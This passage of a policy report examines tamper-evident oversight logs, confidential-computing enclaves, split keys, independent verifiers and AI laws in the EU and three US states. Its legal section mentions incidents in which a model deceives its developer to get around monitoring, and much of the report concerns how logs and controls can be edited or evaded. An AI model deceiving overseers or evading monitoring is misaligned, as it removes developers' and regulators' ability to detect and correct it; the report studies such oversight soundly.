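Keeping an oversight log might offer credibility. Jin and colleagues argue that honest developers could attract customers by proving which safety measures they use. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car operator that could prove in court, after an accident, that the car's model had passed an audit. Such proof can also reveal honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version of a model.

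If careful companies offered this kind of evidence, customers might start to distrust those that did not. But neither team tested whether customers would pay more for it. A bank or hospital could insist on a protected log before buying an agent, and an insurer could charge more if there were no log. A customer has more influence over a small supplier than over a leading developer whose model it badly wants. It would also care mainly about the agent's work for its own business, not the developer's internal experiments.

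### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an oversight log. Its logging rules apply to AI systems it calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's guide to the Act, lists the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

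Under these articles, companies keep the logs that may reveal their own conduct, and neither article requires an enclave. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A company could meet the basic duty with an ordinary database that its own administrators can edit, although the Act has general cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems.

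The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The logging rule will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys. For some of those products, the European Commission may limit the logging duties if other EU safety rules offer at least equal protection.

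The amendments also strengthen outside supervision. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise the system. Providers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents to the office. The office can inspect remotely or on site and can look for a log, but it does not routinely keep a copy. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, whether or not anyone uses the models in a high-risk system.

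Three US states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar requirements (DLA Piper, 2026). Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, send risk assessments to the state, and report serious incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027.

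| Law | Event log | Incident reports | Outside audit | Enclave or outside log keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended | High-risk systems, for at least six months | Serious incidents | Before sale, for some high-risk systems | Not required |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Within 15 days | Not required | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Within 72 hours | Not required | Not required |
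| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | Within 72 hours | Every year from 2028, for large developers | Not required |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of New York's law included outside audits, but the final law does not. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

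Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting safety measures to demonstrating that they work as intended. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and gets access to everything it reasonably needs, which should include any relevant logs. But the auditor visits once a year, and the Act does not require the developer to create a log. If there are no summaries of the log held outside the company, the auditor may be unable to tell whether somebody edited it the week before the visit.

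Incident reports depend on good records too. In New York and Illinois, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses nearly the same standard. A developer that keeps thorough logs will therefore discover more incidents that it has to report, because one that records little may never learn enough to trigger the deadline.

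The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. In Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit rule applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says private individuals cannot sue under the Illinois or New York laws, though other laws may let them sue over the same accident.

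The published frameworks could still make protected logs compulsory for some companies. All three states require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and in New York and Illinois these must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight when the company uses it internally. A developer that promises to keep logs in an enclave and send hourly summaries to an outsider can be penalized for failing to do so. Promising only "appropriate monitoring" carries much less legal risk, so cautious lawyers have a reason to leave the enclave out of the framework.

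## Which arrangements keep one partner from blocking the others?

A model owner may have to wait for a chip maker to build an enclave, and a regulator that wants a reliable log may have to wait for a developer to keep one. Companies can reduce this dependence by doing more themselves, signing contracts, dividing keys or agreeing on standards, and governments can impose legal duties. Under most of these arrangements the chip maker can still block the others, and several give a new party that power.

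### One owner for the chip, the cloud and the model

Google avoids most negotiations by doing nearly everything itself. Its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on personal data from people's phones, and Google's *Private AI Compute* advertises "one integrated Google tech stack". Google designs the TPUs, runs the data centres, owns the model, stores the keys and checks the attestations, so no outside host or verifier can block the model.

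Google still needs some partners. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the ordinary processors in the system use AMD's enclaves, and other companies run the relays that hide users' internet addresses.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute service, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe how the service controls which servers can read a request. The phone encrypts the request with a public key built into its software. A Google key store holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that have a permit. An internal system called Borg Prime issues the permit after checking the server's attestation, which makes it "the central gatekeeper". Anderson and colleagues conclude that a rogue administrator should not be able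 to extract users' data, but Google as a whole could, for example by issuing false permits to altered servers.

If one company is the host, key holder and verifier, no separate partner in those roles can veto the others. Critics can object that this concentrates power and leaves no other firm able to notice misconduct. Google responds by commissioning audits and publishing a fingerprint of each program before using it, and it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestations. Anderson and colleagues say that whoever designs the chip could always build in a way to leak data, but they know of no commercially reasonable precaution that Google left out.

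This reasonably addresses concerns about a dishonest Google employee. It is much less useful to a regulator that wants to check Google's own conduct, because a fingerprint shows that a program has changed but not what it does. The review also excluded the platform based on AMD's enclaves.

Few companies could copy Google, which makes both AI models and the chips that run them. DoCoMo could afford to buy into card companies, but a model owner would have to buy into a maker of AI chips. Common ownership doesn't guarantee speed either, since Google's own AI lab has had to wait for TPUs with confidential computing. Anthropic, which rents TPUs, gains nothing from Google's lab and chip business having the same owner.

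### Contracts and shareholdings

Anthropic relies on long contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

A host with a contract this large would lose a lot by refusing to run the customer's model. Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic to protect, which Fortune (2026) valued at $74.2 billion on paper, based on Anthropic's February valuation. If a dispute cut Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon's stake would lose about $3.7 billion. The dispute would also put at risk business worth more than $10 billion a year on average.

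The investment gives Amazon little formal control, though Amazon can still switch off its own machines without any votes. It consisted of non-voting shares and convertible notes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic business partners are the main holders of its non-voting shares.

A long contract can also weaken the customer's bargaining position. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the machines. Before signing, it could have refused to rent Amazon's Trainium chips until they had an enclave, but now it would have to pay for idle chips while it waited. A model owner that wants an enclave should put a delivery date for it in the contract. Anthropic may have done so, but the detailed terms are not public.

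Some contracts also let the host leave. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 that either side can cancel. InterCapital, an investment firm, gives a notice period of 90 days for what appears to be the same deal. Anthropic could copy a 400-gigabyte model to another host in about five minutes over a fast connection, but finding enough spare computing capacity to replace the host's within three months would be far harder. Anthropic's other hosts would keep part of the service running, so renting from several companies probably protects it better than any single contract.

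### Splitting the key

A model owner that holds its own key keeps the host from reading the weights, but a fault in the owner's key server can stop new copies of the model from starting. The owner can instead divide the key among several holders, so that any large enough group of them can release it.

The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 12. Its owner draws a line that starts at a height of 12 and rises by 5 with each step to the right. Three holders each receive one height: 17 at step one, 22 at step two and 27 at step three. Any two of them can recover the key. For example, the holders of 17 and 27 can work out that the line rises by 10 in two steps, or 5 per step, so it starts at 17 − 5 = 12. One holder alone cannot recover the key, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and a type of arithmetic in which one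 share reveals nothing about the key.

*EigenAI* (2026) applies this method to a service in which other machines can rerun an AI calculation to check it. The key protects users' requests and the model's answers. The holders send their encrypted shares only to an enclave that passes attestation. The enclave rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the request, reruns the model and erases the key.

The main choice is how many holders must agree. Suppose each of three holders has a 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable, and a 5% chance of being willing to misuse its share. If any two are enough, the key has a 97.2% chance of being available, which is the chance that all three respond (0.9³) plus the chance that exactly two do (3 × 0.9² × 0.1).

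| Who has to agree | Key available when needed | Enough holders willing to misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 90% | 5% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All 3 | 72.9% | 0.01% |

If any two of the three holders can approve a request, one refusal cannot stop the service, but two holders can collude. Requiring all three makes collusion 58 times less likely in this example, but gives each holder a veto. A single holder is worse than two of three on both counts. These figures assume that the holders act independently, which is doubtful if one court can give orders to two of them.

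The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design such systems, used a 3-of-3 rule for its own election in 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to count the votes, and all three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost their part, and nobody could recover the result, according to the association's statement, forwarded to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). The cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out, according to heise online's *WTF*. Turner, a journalist at the news site Digit, reports that the association planned to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 rule.

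Model owners have a reason to avoid a simple 2-of-3 rule, since the other two parties could release the key to the owner's weights without its consent. If Anthropic, Amazon and an independent firm each held a share, Anthropic could instead require its own share plus one from either of the others. Neither Amazon nor the firm could then block the service alone, and even together they could not use the key without Anthropic. A thief who broke into Anthropic's key server would also need a second share. But the service would still depend on Anthropic's server, so it would be no more reliable than before.

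The 2-of-3 rule suits encrypted logs better. If the developer, an auditor and a regulator each held a share of the key, the auditor and the regulator could open the log when the developer refused. They could also read users' conversations without telling the developer, so they would need rules about when they may do it.

Even if the partners split the key, the enclave has to rebuild it, so an attacker who breaks into the enclave or forges its attestation gets the whole key. The host can also still turn the enclave off. Anderson and colleagues considered dividing the AI calculation among several providers so that no single one sees the data. They judged this infeasible in practice because running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computing than the simple tasks these methods can handle.

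### Independent verifiers

A host that checks its own enclaves could approve an altered one. With an outside verifier, the host no longer makes that decision. Google, for instance, connected Confidential Space, its service for processing sensitive data in enclaves, to a checking service run by Intel. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Confidential Space calls Intel's service independent. It is independent of Google, but Intel also makes the processors whose evidence the service checks.

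A verifier with no ties to the host or the chip maker has to write and maintain separate checking software for each kind of chip. In *TrustMee*, Sebrechts, Kjällman and Gunn (2026) propose that the evidence carry its own checking program, signed by a trusted party. The verifier would check the signature and run the program, without needing to know how the chip works. This would make it easier to become a verifier. But whoever signs the checking programs could refuse to sign one for a competitor's chip, or sign a faulty one that every verifier then runs.

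A regulator could also be the verifier. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes this for signed statements that link an answer to a model, like those in Schnabl and colleagues' audits. The developer could then no longer misstate which model produced a disputed answer.

All of these verifiers need the chip maker's certificate, which Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes as a basis for trusting a device. The security firm CENSUS tested Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators. Attestation mostly worked as expected, but CENSUS could not independently verify some of the firmware the checks relied on.

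Adding verifiers involves the same choice as splitting a key. If a model owner accepts approval from any one of three verifiers, an outage at one doesn't stop approvals, but the least careful verifier decides what passes. If the owner requires approval from all three, each has a veto.

### Open standards and a choice of chips

A model owner can replace a verifier more easily if all verifiers use the same format. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are writing a specification that adds detail to the IETF architecture by Birkholz and colleagues. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), as the specification is called, defines a single report that covers an Intel processor and Nvidia accelerators together. It applies only to that combination on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it was still a draft in July 2026.

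Other work is at a similar stage. FOSDEM's conference programme *Confidential Computing* (2026) lists an IETF draft on using several verifiers and free software for checking evidence. The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) from MITRE, a US research organisation, is also a draft and gained guidance on accelerator enclaves in March.

The firms with vetoes play a large part in this work. In a newsletter, the Confidential Computing Consortium thanked partners at AMD, Google, Intel and Nvidia for helping to update its website. These firms are hard to leave out because they know the hardware best, and a standard they ignored would be useless. But a standard does not oblige anyone to cooperate. Even after GlobalPlatform gave banks' and operators' intermediaries a common language, an operator could still turn a bank away.

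Supporting chips from several makers removes a veto more directly. Google Cloud offers confidential machines that combine AMD processors with Nvidia accelerators, as well as machines with Intel processors. A model owner that divided its enclaves equally between Intel and AMD could keep its service running at half capacity if one maker revoked its certificates. But it would have to approve two sets of measurements, and a flaw in either maker's enclave could leak the weights. It could not divide its accelerators this way, because only Nvidia's appear to have their own enclaves.

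The host is hard to replace too. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that chip makers have traded resistance to physical attack for speed. Commercial enclaves are therefore "essentially collaboration products between hardware vendors and cloud operators". The chip maker supplies the enclave, and the cloud provider has to guard the building. Even with perfect standards, a model owner could not safely move its weights to just any host with the right chips.

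### A neutral operator or escrow agent

A developer and a regulator who do not trust each other's machines could use a third party's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal for checking how a developer trained a model. The developer would save snapshots of the model during training, and the two sides would run the checks on a neutral computing cluster that they both trusted. Neither side could rig the test or stop it by turning off the machines. The cluster's operator could do both, however, and would still have to buy chips from the usual makers.

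Such an operator would need a lot of money. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and new models in the first half of 2026. If checking that work took 1% as much computing, it would cost about $190 million a year for one developer. For comparison, the Confidential Computing Consortium awarded $91,000 in one round of university research grants (*$91,000 in Grants*), though its whole budget is larger. Developers could threaten to stop paying if they funded the cluster, and companies might fear for their trade secrets if governments funded it.

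The operator would also need authority. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Ansari points out that it inspects nuclear sites with the consent of their countries and cannot shut down a facility by itself. In phone payments, the Dutch start-up Payter was neutral but had no money or authority, and it failed. Singapore's government had money and authority and still needed almost two years of planning.

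One option is to limit the neutral party to keeping signed summaries of developers' logs, which need almost no storage. Several universities or regulators could then each keep a copy, so none of them could block the others by refusing to cooperate.

An escrow agent is another limited option. It would hold a spare key share or a copy of a log and release it only in circumstances the parties agreed on beforehand, such as a bankruptcy or a court order. This protects against a partner that disappears or stops answering. But somebody has to decide whether those circumstances have arisen, and a cautious agent may wait for a court to order the release.

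### What is ready and what needs research

In the same April 2026 study, Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI by how close they are to practical use. The table gives examples.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, cutting off a cloud customer |
| Near term | Attestation using commercial enclaves, registers of AI chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
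| Needs research | Attestation that can withstand a hostile state, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

Nobody has built a prototype of the speculative system. Ansari lists unanswered questions about who would choose the parties, how they would manage their keys and what would happen if one did not respond. EigenAI's split keys do a simpler job, so the system's speculative rating should not count against them.

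The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. One reason for the enclaves' low rating is out of date. Ansari writes that Nvidia's enclaves cannot cover several accelerators at once, but Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight. The cheap physical attacks of 2025 still support the conclusion that enclaves are not ready for use against a government that owns the machines.

Ansari argues that governance hardware can be breakable as long as breaking it leaves evidence that inspectors could find later and attackers cannot cheaply repeat the attack on thousands of chips. This standard is sensible for logs, whose purpose is to reveal tampering. It doesn't work for weights, because a thief may need to break only one enclave, and evidence of the theft will not bring the weights back.

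Features that require new chips will take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

### Legal duties

A government could forbid a gatekeeper from refusing access. The EU obtained such a commitment from Apple when the company opened the iPhone's NFC radio. A similar rule could require a cloud provider to offer its enclaves to competitors on fair terms, or a chip maker to certify every genuine chip.

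Such a duty removes the right to refuse but leaves room to argue about price and delay. It also helps only if the enclave already exists, because a law could stop Google from reserving a TPU enclave for itself but would not create one. Chip makers would need an exception to revoke certificates for compromised chips, and a regulator would have to judge whether they were using it to keep out a competitor.

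For logs, a legal duty may be the only remedy for the developer's lack of interest in being checked. EU and US laws on AI do not yet require an enclave or an outside log keeper. A law that did would stop the developer from deciding whether anyone can detect changes to the log. The developer would still control which events reached the log, unless the law covered that too. A developer that works in several countries might also face contradictory duties. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the EU, the US and China as building incompatible systems of AI rules.

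The main objection to a mandate is that it may come too early. Ansari warns against laws that treat unfinished technology as if it already existed, because nobody can enforce them and regulators lose credibility. Governments should pay for the research first. A law could also preserve a poor design. Some cryptography is built into the chip, so if it becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware. A rule that named a particular type of enclave could keep companies using it long after better ones appeared.

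Lawmakers could avoid much of this by specifying the result instead of the device. They could, for example, require that an outsider be able to detect any change to a log entry more than an hour old. Developers could meet that rule now, without an enclave, by sending out signed hourly summaries, and a regulator could shorten the interval as the technology improved. The same approach would not work for weights. Today's enclaves cannot guarantee that no host can copy them, so a law requiring that guarantee would force developers to stop using outside hosts.
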